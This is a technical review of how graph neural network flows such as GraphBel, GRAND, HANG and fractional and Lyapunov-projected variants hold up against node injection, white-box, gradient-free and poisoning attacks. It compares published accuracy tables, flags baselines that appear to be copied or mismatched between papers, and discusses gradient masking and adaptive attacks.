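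HANG-quad is more robust than HANG but less accurate on clean data. On Cora, it is 7.5 points less accurate on clean data and only 0.7 points more accurate under PGD, so it would be the better choice only if more than 90% of the data came from attacked graphs. On PubMed, it loses 1.8 points on clean data and gains 5.9 under PGD, so it becomes the better choice once about a quarter of the data comes from attacked graphs.

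HANG can also use the GNNGuard filter, which raised its accuracy on Cora under PGD from 78.4% to 86.2%, almost its accuracy on clean data.

### Why GraphBel did so much worse

Both the 2022 and 2023 experiments used TDGIA, so new attacks alone do not explain the difference in results. GraphBel's accuracy under TDGIA fell between the two papers from 62.8% to 39.1% on Cora, from 65.8% to 34.2% on Citeseer and from 85.6% to 52.2% on PubMed.

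Song and colleagues tested on nodes with few edges, which are easier to attack, so their choice of test nodes should have had the opposite effect. The version of the data also explains little, because GraphBel's score differs by 33 points between the refined and standard versions of PubMed, which are almost the same.

The budgets are harder to compare, because Song and colleagues do not say whether their edge limit applies to each new node or to all of them together. Their results suggest that it applies to each node. If the limit on PubMed were 300 edges in total, an attacker could link to at most 300 of about 1,970 test nodes. But GraphSAGE scored 39.22% under SPEIT with no variation between runs, which suggests that it put every test node in the same class, and 300 edges could hardly have caused that. If the limit applies to each node, the budget was up to 2,500 edges on Cora, compared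 with 1,200 in 2023, and the stronger results of 2022 came from tests with the larger budget.

The difference most likely comes from the model itself. In 2022, GraphBel consisted of three or four stacked flows, each running to time 1 with an implicit Adams solver. Zhao and colleagues solved their flows with Euler's method, running to time 3 in steps of 1. They also built on different attack code, so TDGIA may have worked slightly differently. Running both configurations on the same attacked graphs would separate the effect of the model from that of the attack code.

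### Fractional flows

Kang and colleagues compared three flows with their fractional versions, in which each update depends on all earlier states. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks.

| Base model | Cora, ordinary | Cora, fractional | Citeseer, ordinary | Citeseer, fractional | PubMed, ordinary | PubMed, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAND | 36.8 | 56.4 | 42.2 | 61.3 | 44.6 | 59.6 |
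| GraphBel | 63.9 | 69.5 | 47.7 | 60.8 | 67.8 | 82.1 |
| GraphCON | 48.4 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 54.5 | 45.9 | 51.2 |

The fractional version was more accurate under attack in all nine comparisons, by 5 to 20 points, and usually lost little accuracy on clean graphs. The PubMed results for ordinary GraphBel and fractional GRAND varied by about 12 points between runs. On Cora, the fractional versions of GRAND and GraphCON were still less accurate than a network that ignores edges, which scored 61.75%.

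Kang and colleagues found that accuracy under injection fell as they raised the order $\beta$ towards 1, and took this as support for their theorem that a lower order gives a tighter bound. Chu and colleagues later found that a higher order improved accuracy under attack in their projected fractional flows, and took this as support for their theory that a higher order makes features converge faster. A low order seems to help some flows and harm others, and neither theory predicts both results.

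GNNGuard helps fractional flows too. On PubMed under PGD, it raised fractional GraphCON from 51.2% to 83.4%, and ordinary GraphCON from 45.9% to 63.6%.

### Two scores for one model

GraphBel's 63.9% on Cora under PGD is hard to reconcile with the 40.0% that Zhao and colleagues reported a year earlier. Neither paper explains the difference. Both used the same attack and stated budget, and GAT scored 38.3% in the earlier experiments and 38.8% in the later ones, so the attack was about equally strong.

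However, GraphBel itself had changed. Its clean accuracy on Cora was 79.1% in 2024, seven points lower than in 2023 and closer to the 75.9% of 2022. Kang and colleagues probably trained it with different settings, possibly including a different stopping time, since their speed test ran the flows to time 10, while Zhao and colleagues used time 3.

Changing only the solver can have an effect this large. In a test on Citeseer by Zhao and colleagues, GraphBel's accuracy under PGD was 55.7% with Euler's method and 40.1% with the adaptive Dormand–Prince solver, while its clean accuracy was 69.6% with Euler's method and 74.6% with Dormand–Prince. The two papers' results on Cora and Citeseer show the same trade-off, with the version that had lower clean accuracy being more robust. This would be expected if some settings make the model rely less on neighbours. PubMed is an exception, since the 2024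 version was better there both with and without the attack.

Differences this large between configurations of one model are larger than many of the differences between models. A ten-point gap between two flows in the same table may therefore be due to their settings rather than their equations.

### Projected flows

The Lyapunov projection, which forces a learned energy to decrease throughout the flow, brought large accuracy gains on two of the three citation graphs. Chu and colleagues report these accuracies under PGD. IL denotes an ordinary flow with the projection, and FL denotes a fractional flow with the projection.

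| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAND | 36.8 | 42.2 | 44.6 |
| IL-GRAND | 79.0 | 71.6 | 63.0 |
| FL-GRAND | 80.8 | 72.0 | 61.7 |
| GraphBel | 63.9 | 47.7 | 67.8 |
| IL-GraphBel | 80.9 | 72.8 | 69.1 |
| FL-GraphBel | 82.6 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| HANG | 78.4 | 72.3 | 81.8 |

On Cora, the projection more than doubled GRAND's accuracy, and four of the six projected models outperformed HANG. On PubMed, HANG beat the best projected model by 7.6 points under PGD and 13 points under TDGIA. Chu and colleagues left HANG-quad out of the comparison, though it had reached 87.7% on PubMed in 2023. The stability proof applies equally to all three graphs, so it cannot explain why the projection raised GRAND's accuracy by 42 points on Cora but only 18 on PubMed.

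The PubMed figures for fractional GraphBel make the projection's benefit even more doubtful. In the 2026 table by Chu and colleagues, the model without the projection scores 72.0% under PGD and 72.5% under TDGIA, whereas Kang and colleagues reported 82.1% and 82.7% in 2024. The MetaGIA entries are identical in the two papers, including the standard deviation, which suggests that Chu and colleagues took at least part of this row from the earlier table. If the 2024 figures are right, the projection lowered accuracy by 8 points under PGD and 10 under TDGIA.

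Another baseline seems to come from the wrong experiment. GRAND's clean accuracy on Cora is 82.2% in the 2026 table, which matches the unattacked result from the 2024 poisoning tests. In the 2024 injection tests, it was 85.9%. Using 85.9% as the baseline reduces the projection's gain in clean accuracy from 6.6 to 3.0 points.

Qiyu Kang and Kai Zhao co-wrote all four papers, and the later tables reuse numbers from the earlier ones. Agreement between the papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

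### Larger budgets

HANG and HANG-quad differ most when the attacker can add many more nodes. Zhao et al. and Chu et al. both raised the budget on Cora from 80 new nodes with 40 edges each to 200 with 160 each. The smaller budget lets the attacker add 3,200 edges, about 60% of Cora's original number, and the larger one 32,000, almost six times the original number.

| Model | PGD, 80 nodes | PGD, 200 nodes | TDGIA, 80 nodes | TDGIA, 200 nodes | MetaGIA, 80 nodes | MetaGIA, 200 nodes |
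|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 75.8 | 66.0 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 74.4 | 68.4 |
| HANG-quad | 78.4 | 29.6 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 78.1 | 16.7 |
| FL-GraphBel | 81.7 | 66.4 | 79.7 | 64.3 | 71.6 | 58.6 |
| FL-GRAND | 73.8 | 52.0 | 75.2 | 55.5 | 72.6 | 50.9 |
| GraphBel | 33.7 | 50.5 | 28.7 | 34.3 | 33.6 | 64.4 |
| GRAND | 34.0 | 32.2 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 33.4 | 32.5 |

HANG-quad is slightly better than HANG under the smaller PGD and MetaGIA attacks, but its accuracy falls sharply under the larger ones. Under PGD, its accuracy was 76.7% with 100 new nodes and 60 edges each, but 59.8% with 140 nodes and 100 edges each. Zhao and colleagues concluded that adding Lyapunov stability to energy conservation helps only against small changes. This agrees with the theory, which guarantees a safe region around an equilibrium but not the size of that region.

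In Chu and colleagues' results, their models became clearly less accurate as the attack budget grew, although they describe the models as consistently stable. FL-GRAND lost about 20 points under each attack, and FL-GraphBel lost 13 to 15. At the largest budget, HANG was more accurate than either model by at least 14 points under TDGIA and at least 9.8 under MetaGIA.

GraphBel's accuracy rose as the attack grew, from 33.6% to 64.4% under MetaGIA. Song and colleagues had seen similar increases. When they raised the TDGIA budget on PubMed from 300 nodes to 1,200, GAT's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 57.2%. In those tests, GraphBel's accuracy changed little on PubMed and Citeseer but fell by up to six points on Cora under SPEIT. Song and colleagues concluded that the number of injected nodes and edges has little effect on robustness.

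Another possible explanation is that the attacker could measure the damage only to the substitute model, the GCN. An attacker who could measure the damage to GraphBel directly would never do worse with a larger budget, because they could leave part of it unused. In the PGD tests on Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 31.23% at every budget from 100 new nodes upwards, with no variation between runs, so it had probably put all test nodes in one class. Adding more nodes could not lower the GCN's accuracy any further, and did not necessarily do more harm to GraphBel.

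## Attacks with full knowledge of the model

Song et al., Zhao et al. and Chu et al. each repeated some of their injection attacks as white-box attacks, using gradients from the target model rather than from a GCN substitute.

### GraphBel, GRAND and HANG

The table gives per cent accuracy under white-box attack in the 2022 experiments of Song and colleagues.

| Model | Cora, SPEIT | Cora, TDGIA | Citeseer, SPEIT | Citeseer, TDGIA | PubMed, SPEIT | PubMed, TDGIA |
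|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphBel | 49.0 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
| GAT | 19.2 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| APPNP | 19.8 | 51.9 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 77.6 | 77.3 |
| GNNGuard with GCN | 80.2 | 78.4 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| GNNGuard with GraphBel | 71.9 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 85.3 | 81.4 |

GraphBel's accuracy under white-box attacks was 10 to 13 points lower than under transferred attacks on Cora and Citeseer, but less than 2 points lower on PubMed. Song and colleagues took these results as further evidence that flows are intrinsically robust. However, GraphBel is the only flow in their white-box comparison, which omits plain heat flow and GRAND, both of which had done worse than GraphBel under transferred SPEIT attacks. The layered APPNP was also within a point of GraphBel on Cora under TDGIA.

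A year later, Zhao and colleagues attacked five flows.

| Model | Cora, PGD | Cora, TDGIA | Citeseer, PGD | Citeseer, TDGIA | PubMed, PGD | PubMed, TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 67.7 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 63.3 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| HANG-quad | 78.0 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| GraphCON | 42.1 | 19.0 | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 31.5 |
| GraphBel | 37.2 | 15.5 | 32.2 | 16.3 | 39.3 | 30.2 |
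| GRAND | 36.0 | 14.7 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 39.5 | 36.2 |
| GAT | 31.0 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 17.5 | 38.0 | 24.4 |
| GCN | 35.8 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 21.1 | 39.0 | 42.6 |

Under the TDGIA attack on Cora, GraphBel's accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 52.6% in 2022, when it had a different configuration. GraphBel, GRAND and GraphCON were all less accurate under TDGIA than GCN, the simplest layered network, on both Cora and PubMed. Using continuous time gave these three models no dependable advantage over GCN against an attacker who knows the model.

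GCN's figures, including the standard deviations, are the same as in the transfer tests. The target GCN in those tests was probably the substitute itself, which would make its "transferred" results white-box results.

HANG scored 5 to 17 points lower than under the transferred attacks but stayed far ahead of the other flows. HANG-quad's scores hardly changed. On Coauthor, both stayed above 93%, while every other model fell below 14%. Zhao and colleagues attribute HANG-quad's results to its combination of Lyapunov stability and energy conservation. Another possible explanation is that damaging graphs exist but the attacks failed to find them.

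### Projected flows and adversarial training

Chu and colleagues ran white-box attacks on their projected flows in 2026, on Cora and Citeseer only. They also combined the fractional versions with adversarial training, which generates attacked inputs during training and adjusts the weights to classify them correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\rho}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\rho),\, y\big)\Big]$$

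The inner maximisation looks for the most harmful change $\rho$, and the outer minimisation then reduces the loss on the changed data.

Some baselines in their Cora table are wrong. The accuracies under attack listed for GraphCON, 35.83% and 33.05%, are GCN's from the 2023 table, with the same standard deviations. GraphCON's 2023 figures were 42.09% and 19.01%. The clean accuracy listed for HANG, 88.31%, is also GCN's, and HANG's was 87.13%. HANG's accuracies under attack are correct. The table below uses the 2023 figures for GraphCON. IL and FL again denote ordinary and fractional flows with the Lyapunov projection, and AT denotes adversarial training.

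| Model | Cora, PGD | Cora, TDGIA | Citeseer, PGD | Citeseer, TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAND | 36.0 | 14.7 | 38.6 | 30.1 |
| IL-GRAND | 70.0 | 58.6 | 66.6 | 54.9 |
| FL-GRAND | 72.2 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 54.3 |
| FL-GRAND with AT | 72.8 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 55.4 |
| GraphBel | 37.2 | 15.5 | 32.2 | 16.3 |
| IL-GraphBel | 59.9 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 |
| FL-GraphBel | 59.4 | 67.5 | 66.2 | 75.6 |
| FL-GraphBel with AT | 61.4 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
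| GraphCON | 42.1 | 19.0 | 42.8 | 33.6 |
| IL-GraphCON | 53.5 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 66.1 |
| FL-GraphCON | 53.0 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 66.5 |
| FL-GraphCON with AT | 53.9 | 55.9 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| HANG | 67.7 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 63.3 |

The projected flows were 9 to 59 points more accurate than their base flows in every case, but it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the projection. The figures for GRAND and GraphBel are from 2023, whereas the 2026 transfer tests used a version of GraphBel whose clean accuracy on Cora was seven points lower. If the projected flows have different settings from the 2023 models, the gain also reflects those differences.

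Chu and colleagues write that their models outperform HANG in most settings. Without adversarial training, the models did so in only 8 of the 24 white-box comparisons. On Cora, a network that ignores the edges has an accuracy of 61.75%. Each projected flow fell below that level under at least one of the two attacks, while HANG stayed above it under both. Chu and colleagues again left out HANG-quad, whose 2023 results on Cora are better than those of all their models.

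Adversarial training raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 2 points on average. The largest gain was 7 points, for FL-GraphCON on Citeseer under PGD. The text attributes gains of 4.25 and 0.46 points on Citeseer to FL-GRAND, but the table lists them under FL-GraphBel. Chu and colleagues didn't apply adversarial training to HANG or a layered network, so the results don't show whether it helps projected flows more than it helps other models.

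### When gradients mislead the attacker

Under gradient masking, damaging inputs exist, but an attack that follows the gradient misses them. For example, suppose the attacker controls one number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the model's loss is

$$\ell(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$$

The loss rises overall from left to right, with small ripples. An attack that starts at 0 and follows the gradient in short steps stops at the top of the first ripple, at $x \approx 0.035$, where the loss is 0.13. It never reaches $x \approx 0.92$, where the loss is 1.01.

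An attack without gradients can do better by measuring the loss at two points some distance apart and moving toward the one with the higher loss. At the top of the first ripple, points 0.2 to either side give an average slope of about 1.05, so the attack keeps moving right. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses this idea when the attacker controls many numbers. It chooses a random change to all of them, measures the loss with that change added and then subtracted, and estimates the slope from the two losses.

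The potential energy in HANG-quad contains a sine, so ripples of this kind are possible. It is not known whether the trained model has them.

A correct gradient can also lead an attack to target the wrong nodes. Attacks often maximise cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With two classes, a node classified correctly by a margin of 10 contributes about 0.00005 to the slope of this loss, while a node misclassified by the same margin contributes almost 1. The attack then mainly makes existing errors worse instead of causing new ones. A model with very confident predictions can look robust for this reason alone.

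### White-box attacks that did less harm

An attacker who knows the model can also run the transferred attack, so a well-executed white-box attack should do at least as much harm, apart from random variation. If it does less, the attacker has missed a more harmful graph that a less informed attacker found. On Citeseer, the white-box attack did less harm than the transferred attack to seven models.

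| Model | Attack | Clean | Transferred | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG-quad | PGD | 71.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| GRAND | PGD | 75.0 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| GraphCON | PGD | 74.8 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| IL-GraphBel | TDGIA | 74.6 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| FL-GraphBel | TDGIA | 74.7 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| IL-GraphCON | TDGIA | 64.1 | 60.2 | 66.1 |
| FL-GraphCON | TDGIA | 74.4 | 64.1 | 66.5 |

HANG-quad's result is weak evidence of masking. The difference is only 1.1 points, and PGD injection connects new nodes at random, so the two attacks probably used different edges. GRAND and GraphCON show slightly larger differences even though neither withstood the attacks, so small reversals can come from chance and imperfect optimisation.

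The projected GraphBel is a clearer case. Its gap of 3.7 points over ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.3, is about eight standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance if the runs were independent. The white-box attack did no measurable harm, while the transferred attack lowered the model's accuracy by about 3 points.

The projection also changed which attack was more harmful. TDGIA, which chooses its edges, did much more harm than PGD against the original GraphBel, but less than PGD against the projected versions on both Cora and Citeseer. This suggests that TDGIA's optimisation stopped working once the projection was in place.

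The projection itself could be the cause. It divides by $\lVert \nabla V \rVert^2$, where $V$ is the learned energy, and it sends the features toward the origin, where this divisor approaches zero. Gradients that pass through such a division can become unstable.

These four TDGIA results on Citeseer are also half of the eight cases in which a projected flow beat HANG. White-box PGD limits the robustness of the projected GraphBel on Citeseer to 67.0%, and the higher 75.4% figure does not change that limit.

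This evidence doesn't prove that the models mask their gradients. The white-box and transfer tests may have used different training runs or settings, and since the Cora figures contain copying errors, the Citeseer figures may be wrong too. To prove masking, someone would have to find a graph within the attack budget that does more harm than the white-box attack did. Without a certificate, it would be just as hard to prove that no such graph exists.

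This kind of test is most needed for HANG-quad, because its white-box results are the best of any flow. At the standard budget on Cora, none of the five published attacks, three transferred and two white-box, reduced its accuracy by more than 2.3 points. But its accuracy collapsed under larger transferred attacks, so it does respond to injected nodes. HANG-quad could be stable only up to a limited attack size, or the attacks at the standard budget could have been weak. Repeating the white-box attack at intermediate budgets would help distinguish these explanations. If the gradients are useful to the attacker, HANG-quad should collapse at a smaller budget under white-box attacks than under transferred ones.

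Layered defences can show the same warning sign. In 2022, GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora was 80.2% under white-box SPEIT, higher than under the transferred attack (78.5%) or on clean data (79.4%). When GNNGuard removes an edge, no gradient passes through it, so the attacker cannot tell how to change a new node's features to get past the filter.

### Stabilised neural ODEs for images

Research on images had already produced a stable differential equation with impressive white-box results that did not last. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built a network from blocks of the form

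$$\dot z = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z), \qquad \dot x = \sigma(-W^{\top}z - \gamma x)$$

Without the nonlinear function $\sigma$ and the damping $\gamma$, the combined length of $x$ and $z$ stays constant, as in a frictionless oscillator. Huang and colleagues proved Lyapunov stability when $\sigma$ is an increasing function and $\gamma$ is small and positive, though they set $\gamma$ to zero in most of their experiments.

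They tested the design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A residual network with one stabilised block as its first layer kept 62.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, without adversarial training. A residual network that Huang and colleagues trained adversarially kept 45.2%, and its accuracy on unattacked images was 15 points lower.

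Huang and colleagues then trained a larger version with different solvers, and did the same with an ordinary neural ODE that lacked the stabilising structure.

| Model | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised | Euler, step 1 | 94.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stabilised | RK4, step 1 | 92.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stabilised | Dormand–Prince, tolerance 0.1 | 94.2 | 71.2 | 63.2 |
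| Stabilised | Dormand–Prince, tolerance 0.001 | 94.3 | 63.9 | 46.2 |
| Ordinary | Euler, step 1 | 87.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Dormand–Prince, tolerance 0.1 | 87.4 | 42.7 | 13.1 |

The robustness disappeared completely when the solver used fixed steps, even though the stability theorem applies to the equation regardless of the solver. With adaptive steps, even the ordinary neural ODE appeared somewhat robust.

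Two further attacks on the smaller network found adversarial inputs that PGD had missed, which showed that the apparent robustness was false. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between class scores, reduced the stabilised network's accuracy to 0%. SPSA reduced it to 11.7%. The adversarially trained network kept 39.8% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner and 66.0% under SPSA.

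Huang and colleagues blame the adaptive choice of steps. The solver chooses its steps using an error estimate that depends on the image, so the steps shift as the attacker changes the pixels. With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver's first intermediate stop moved from time 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 attack steps. With a tolerance of 0.001, it moved only from 0.097 to 0.094, but an extra stop appeared near the end. The attacker therefore computes each gradient for one sequence of steps, but the solver may use a different sequence on the changed image.

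The link between adaptive steps and masking is strong, but the explanation for it is less certain. Looser tolerances did not always increase the apparent robustness, and the experiments did not separate the effect of the shifting steps from that of other sources of inaccurate gradients.

### What the solver can explain in graph flows

Huang and colleagues' proposed mechanism cannot explain HANG-quad's results, because Zhao and colleagues used fixed Euler steps, which don't shift when the features change. The solver could still mislead the attacker if the attack code used the adjoint method, which runs the equation backwards. On the three-node path, for example, one Euler step of length 1 under plain averaging turns the pattern $(1, 0, -1)$ into zero, and running the equation backwards cannot recover it. Direct backpropagation avoids this problem.

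Song and colleagues compared the implicit Adams solver used for their GraphBel results with other solvers on Citeseer. Accuracy under SPEIT ranged from 62.9% to 67.0% and was highest with the adaptive Dormand–Prince method. But they used transferred attacks, which never compute the target model's gradients, so this comparison cannot detect gradient masking. Detecting it would require a white-box attack that computes gradients with a fixed-step solver and then tests the resulting graph on the original model.

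For the same reason, masking cannot explain good results under transferred attacks, including HANG's.

### Adaptive attacks on graph defences

The white-box tests of flows used standard attacks, not adaptive ones designed for the specific defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on seven defences, which they chose before running any experiments to represent the main types. None of the seven is a flow, including the one they call GRAND, which is the Graph Random Neural Network, a model that randomly deletes features during training.

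Attackers begin with simple checks, such as transferring an attack from a related model or trying every possible change of a single edge. They then run a gradient-based attack and modify any part of the defence that blocks its gradients. For example, they may remove a hard filter, replace an unstable operation with a smoother one or keep divisors from becoming very small. These changes apply only during the search for a harmful graph, which is then tested against the complete, unmodified defence.

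SVD-GCN shows how this works. It replaces the adjacency matrix $A$ with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest patterns of connection and discards most changes made by standard attacks. Differentiating through the approximation gives very unstable gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore approximated the effect of an edge change $\delta A$ by

$$\operatorname{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \operatorname{LRA}(A) + \delta A \odot W(A)$$

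where LRA is the low-rank approximation and the weights $W(A)$ measure how well each possible edge fits the patterns that survive. The attacker then chooses edges that the defence will keep. This reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in another, on a version of Cora.

Attacking ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph during training, required a different approach because harmful edges found for one trained copy did little damage to copies trained with other random seeds. The attackers solved this by using several trained copies and picking one at random for each attack step.

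They also changed the attacker's loss. For attacks on the whole test set, they often used $\tanh$ of the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The slope of this loss is largest for nodes near the decision boundary and almost zero for nodes that are already clearly misclassified, so the attacker doesn't waste its budget on them.

Under these attacks, most of the seven defences did little or no better than an undefended GCN, and some did worse. GNNGuard was among them, which casts further doubt on its near-perfect scores in the 2022 injection tests, although Mujkanovic and colleagues changed existing edges instead of injecting nodes. They also published their altered graphs so that other models can be tested on them.

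The same method would suit HANG-quad and the projected flows. When computing gradients, an attacker could replace HANG-quad's sine with a smoother function or leave out the projection's division, then evaluate the resulting graph on the unmodified model. A margin-based loss and several random starting points would make the test stronger.

### An attack without gradients

A recent attack on node features avoids the problem of misleading gradients altogether. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive it from a GCN without its nonlinear functions. With $L$ layers and $W$ for the product of all weight matrices, a feature change $\Delta X$ alters the class scores by $\hat A^L\, \Delta X\, W$. The attacker wants to make this as large as possible when the squared size of $\Delta X$ is at most $\gamma$. The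 solution has a closed form:

$$\Delta X = \sqrt{\gamma}\; v\, w_1^{\top}, \qquad v_i = \sqrt{\frac{d_i + 1}{\sum_j (d_j + 1)}}$$

The vector $w_1$, which depends only on the model, is the combination of features that the weights amplify most. The vector $v$ determines how much each node changes and depends only on the node degrees $d_i$. On the three-node path, its entries are 0.53, 0.65 and 0.53, so the middle node changes most.

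The attack, called SepAttack, needs the model's weights but not its gradients. On Cora and Citeseer, it did more damage than Nettack in every targeted test and ran up to 70 times faster. Mafi and colleagues also applied it to four other layered networks, including GAT and APPNP. They report that it was 97% to 104% as effective on graphs with continuous features.

The formula also applies to linear heat flow, the simplest flow. With a linear encoder and decoder, a feature change $\Delta X$ changes the scores by $e^{-tL}\Delta X\, W$, where $L$ is now the symmetric Laplacian $I - \hat A$. This flow damps every pattern except $v$, because $Lv = 0$. The same feature change is therefore the most harmful at every stopping time, and longer diffusion does not weaken it. But diffusion shrinks the differences between classes, so the attack becomes stronger relative to them.

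HANG and the projected flows are nonlinear, so they have no single matrix $W$. An attacker could still compute the feature change on a GCN or a linear flow and apply it to these models. Gradient masking could not protect them, because the attack never uses their gradients. A large drop in HANG-quad's accuracy would reveal a weakness that the published white-box attacks did not expose.

A small drop would mean less, since the formula is optimal only for a linear model and maximises the change in scores, not the number of errors. The basic attack also changes the features of every node, whereas the injection tests leave the original nodes unchanged. Mafi and colleagues describe a restricted version that changes only nodes the attacker controls, which could be injected ones, but they do not claim it is optimal.

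## Attacks on the training graph

Because the model trains on the damaged graph, a poisoning attack can do less or more harm than the same change after training.

For example, suppose nodes' own features indicate the right class 70% of the time, and their neighbours' features do so 90% of the time. A model trained on the clean graph learns to rely on neighbours' features. If an attacker then rewires the graph so that these features indicate the right class only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 40%. A model trained on the rewired graph can learn to rely on nodes' own features instead and reach 70% accuracy. But an attacker who has the training labels can leave neighbours' features reliable at the training nodes and make them misleading elsewhere. The model then learns to rely on neighbours' features again, and accuracy on the test nodes is still about 40%.

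The stability theory for flows doesn't cover this situation. Most of its theorems compare two solutions with the same weights. In principle, a bound on changes to the equation could account for changed weights, but no theorem limits how far poisoned data can move the weights.

### One set of poisoned graphs

Nearly all the published results use the same attacked graphs. Jin and colleagues, who introduced the defence Pro-GNN in 2020, made them by running Metattack on several graphs, and the open-source library DeepRobust distributes them. The attack changes 5% to 25% of the edges. Models train on 10% of the nodes, use another 10% for validation and classify the remaining 80%. The papers by Zhao, Kang, Chu and Eliasof and their colleagues all follow this setup.

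The largest attack, which changes 25% of the edges, is severe. The version of Cora in these tests has 5,069 edges and about 250 training nodes, so the attack changes about five edges for every training node.

Because different papers use the same attacked graphs, their results are easier to compare than the injection results. But Metattack generated these graphs to attack a GCN, so for every other model they are transferred attacks. This is clearest on Citeseer, where GCN's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 56.9% when the share of changed edges rose from 20% to 25%, while the accuracies of GAT, GRAND, GraphBel and GraphCON rose by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

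### How Pro-GNN cleans a graph

Pro-GNN treats the poisoned adjacency matrix $A$ as a noisy measurement and learns a corrected matrix $S$ together with the weights $\theta$ of a GCN:

$$\min_{S,\theta}\; \lVert S-A\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert S\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert S\rVert_* + \lambda\operatorname{tr}(X^{\top}L_S X) + \gamma\,\ell\big(f_\theta(S,X),y\big)$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the given graph. The second favours few edges. The third is the sum of the singular values of $S$, which favours a few strong patterns of connection over many weak ones. The fourth is the Dirichlet energy of the input features on the corrected graph, so an edge between dissimilar nodes adds more to the loss than one between similar nodes. The last term is the usual training loss.

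Making this correction during training is slow. Eliasof and colleagues found that one training epoch on Cora took 1,681 milliseconds for Pro-GNN and 9 milliseconds for their own model, CSGNN. Prediction is fast afterwards because $S$ no longer changes.

### Polblogs and PubMed

The table shows the percentage accuracy that Zhao and colleagues report under Metattack. They took the figures for GCN, GAT and Pro-GNN from Jin and colleagues.

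| Model | Polblogs, clean | Polblogs, 5% | Polblogs, 20% | Polblogs, 25% | PubMed, clean | PubMed, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG-quad | 94.6 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| GRAND | 95.6 | 77.6 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 85.1 | 83.7 |
| HANG | 94.8 | 80.2 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Pro-GNN | 93.2 | 93.3 | 79.6 | 63.2 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| GraphCON | 93.1 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 58.7 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
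| GraphBel | 85.1 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| GAT | 95.4 | 83.7 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| GCN | 95.7 | 73.1 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 87.2 | 75.5 |

Polblogs has no node features, so the experiments give each blog an identity vector that distinguishes it from the others but contains no information about its politics. A model can learn about an unlabelled blog only from its links, so it has no features to rely on when the links are false. Pro-GNN also cannot use its feature penalty.

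HANG-quad is far ahead on Polblogs, although its accuracy with 25% of the edges changed has a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so some training runs must have scored well below the average. GraphBel, which did best among the flows in the 2022 injection tests, is close to guessing between the two classes once 5% of the edges have changed. Pro-GNN beats GRAND and HANG by more than ten points at every attack smaller than 25%, but falls behind both at 25%.

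Zhao and colleagues conclude that Lyapunov stability makes HANG more robust here. Conserving energy is not sufficient, since HANG does slightly worse than GRAND at 25%. But HANG and HANG-quad differ in more than stability. HANG computes its energy with two GCN layers, the architecture that Metattack targeted, while the potential energy in HANG-quad comes from a single attention layer. Separating the effect of stability from that of architecture would require an experiment that changed only stability.

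Metattack barely affects any of the flows on PubMed, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that flows resist it. A simpler explanation is that these models rely mostly on the words in each paper. GraphBel's accuracy even rises by a point when the attack changes a quarter of the edges, which is hard to explain if its predictions depend much on them. Testing a network that ignores the edges would settle the question, but none of the tables includes one. GCN-Jaccard, which isn't a flow, is also robust on PubMed. It deletes edges between papers with dissimilar words, then trains an ordinary GCN, and reaches 83.7% with 25% of the edges changed, the same as GRAND.

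### Fractional flows

Kang and colleagues tested flows with and without a fractional time derivative on the poisoned graphs, and Chu and colleagues later added the Lyapunov projection. The table gives accuracy with 25% of edges changed.

| Graph | Base flow | Ordinary | Fractional | Projected | Fractional and projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GRAND | 55.3 | 64.5 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| Cora | GraphBel | 62.3 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
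| Cora | GraphCON | 53.2 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Citeseer | GRAND | 60.2 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| Citeseer | GraphBel | 61.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
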